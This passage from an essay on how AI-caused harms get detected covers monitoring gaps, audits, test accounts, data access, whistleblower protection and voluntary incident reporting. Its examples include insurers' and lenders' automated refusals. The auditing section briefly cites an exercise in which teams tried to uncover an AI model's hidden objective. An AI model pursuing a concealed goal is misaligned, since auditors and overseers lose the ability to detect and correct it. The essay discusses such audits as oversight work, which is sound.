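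Even at well-equipped companies, automated monitors miss many failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those people could include the company's own engineers, so this isn't the share that customers found. A wrongful refusal is probably harder for a monitor to catch than many technical faults, because the software can produce one while working exactly as designed.

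Rao and colleagues list cost, a shortage of qualified staff and competitive pressure among the other barriers. A deployer may also prefer not to know about failures, because evidence of a doubled refusal rate could help customers sue. A company that must report what it learns can also limit what it has to report by investigating less. The crash order has this weakness too, since it does not require companies to gather more details about a crash they have reported.

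Deployers may also count a harm as a success, as Michigan's unemployment agency did when its fraud findings rose sharply. An insurer that monitors costs could be pleased with the 30 extra refusals, and its managers might ask for an explanation only if refusals fell.

### Auditors and test accounts

An outside auditor has less reason to welcome those refusals, but can examine only what the deployer provides. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams tried to discover an AI model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the model's training data, and the team without that data failed. An audit can also miss failures that its test doesn't measure. The bias audits that New York City requires compare selection rates across groups, so they would miss a hiring program that randomly rejected good candidates from every group.

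Investigators can use test accounts without the deployer's cooperation. The Instacart investigation showed that testers can discover that prices differ without knowing whether a person, a spreadsheet or AI sets them. The method works well for prices because testers can get a quote instantly and usually for free.

Testing with new accounts works less well for the driver who pays €80 too much. The prediction that she won't shop around probably relies on her years as a customer. A new account has no such history, so every tester might get the low price. Investigators would need real customers willing to share their renewal quotes, including customers with similar cars and records.

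Detecting unequal refusals takes many more tests than detecting unequal prices. If a lender refuses 10% of one group and 15% of another, testers would need about 700 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fake loan applications would also have to pass identity checks and could break the law. Testers can't reasonably invent 1,400 benefit claimants or cancer patients, so outsiders need real records to find failures in welfare and medicine.

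### Who gets to see the data

Most outsiders can't get records like those that revealed the bias in the American health-risk score. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but it doesn't cover banks, insurers or employers.

Companies also share data voluntarily, which can distort what the public learns. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, describes NHTSA's crash reports as the only national data on crashes involving self-driving vehicles (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, which Waymo shares voluntarily. A company whose cars crashed often would have less reason to share its mileage, so the best-studied systems may be safer than the rest.

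Privacy is a better reason than embarrassment for a company to refuse to share activity logs. Rao and colleagues note that logs can contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that even the times and details of activity can identify someone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive records and making them available to investigators on request. This protects privacy better than publishing them, but someone must already suspect a problem to request them.

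### Employees who speak up

Suppose an analyst at the insurer finds the doubled refusal rate, and her manager tells her to leave it out of the monthly report. Monitoring has worked, but nobody outside the company will know unless she tells them. Whistleblowers can reveal this kind of failure faster than an audit can, and show that the company knew about it.

An insurance company employee who disclosed her employer's refusals would be taking a considerable risk. SB 53 wouldn't protect her, because it protects only certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers. More general whistleblower laws often protect people who report illegal conduct, but she may not know whether the refusals are illegal. The insurer could also argue that she disclosed customers' data or trade secrets.

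In aviation, employees have the less drastic option of voluntary reporting. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine safety-critical American industries. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. Wei and Heim warn that one system can rarely serve both learning and punishment, because people won't volunteer their mistakes if they expect a fine.

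If the benefits caseworker could report the chatbot's mistake confidentially, without risking her job, her office could warn her colleagues and recheck their cases. But the same protection could also shield a manager who had ignored earlier warnings, so the office would need a separate way to deal with him.

Well-organised reporting can be very thorough when professionals can see the event. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimates that the aviation agency's systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, whereas most harmful drug reactions go unreported. Such a collision is much easier to recognise than a drug reaction, and a biased refusal is probably harder than either.

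### What only the affected person can report

Company records can reveal diffuse harms that the people affected can't see, such as the insurer's doubled refusal rate. Sidhu and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that companies may be unable to detect some harms, especially diffuse ones, and that finding these depends entirely on reports from the people affected. Their argument does hold for harms that happen outside a company's records. A chatbot company can read a conversation about suicide, for example, but it can't see what the user did after closing the app.

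When AI is used in a scam, the deployer is the criminal, who won't monitor the results for harm or file an incident report. If the scammer clones a voice, the company that made the voice software may detect suspicious use of its own service, but not if he runs the software on his own computer. Unless a bank notices an unusual payment, the authorities learn of the theft only when the victim or a relative tells them.

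Wei and Heim describe a study of an emergency department in which staff reports identified new incidents most often, but reports from patients and their families helped find others.

Statistics are a poor substitute for a report from the person affected when the mistake concerns only her. Suppose a lender's model rejects a woman because her file includes a debt owed by someone else with the same name. The model's refusal rates look normal for every group, an auditor finds that it scores the recorded debt correctly, and a test account with a different name gets a loan. The applicant may be the only person who would recognise that the debt isn't hers, and she can report the mistake only if the lender shows her the record.
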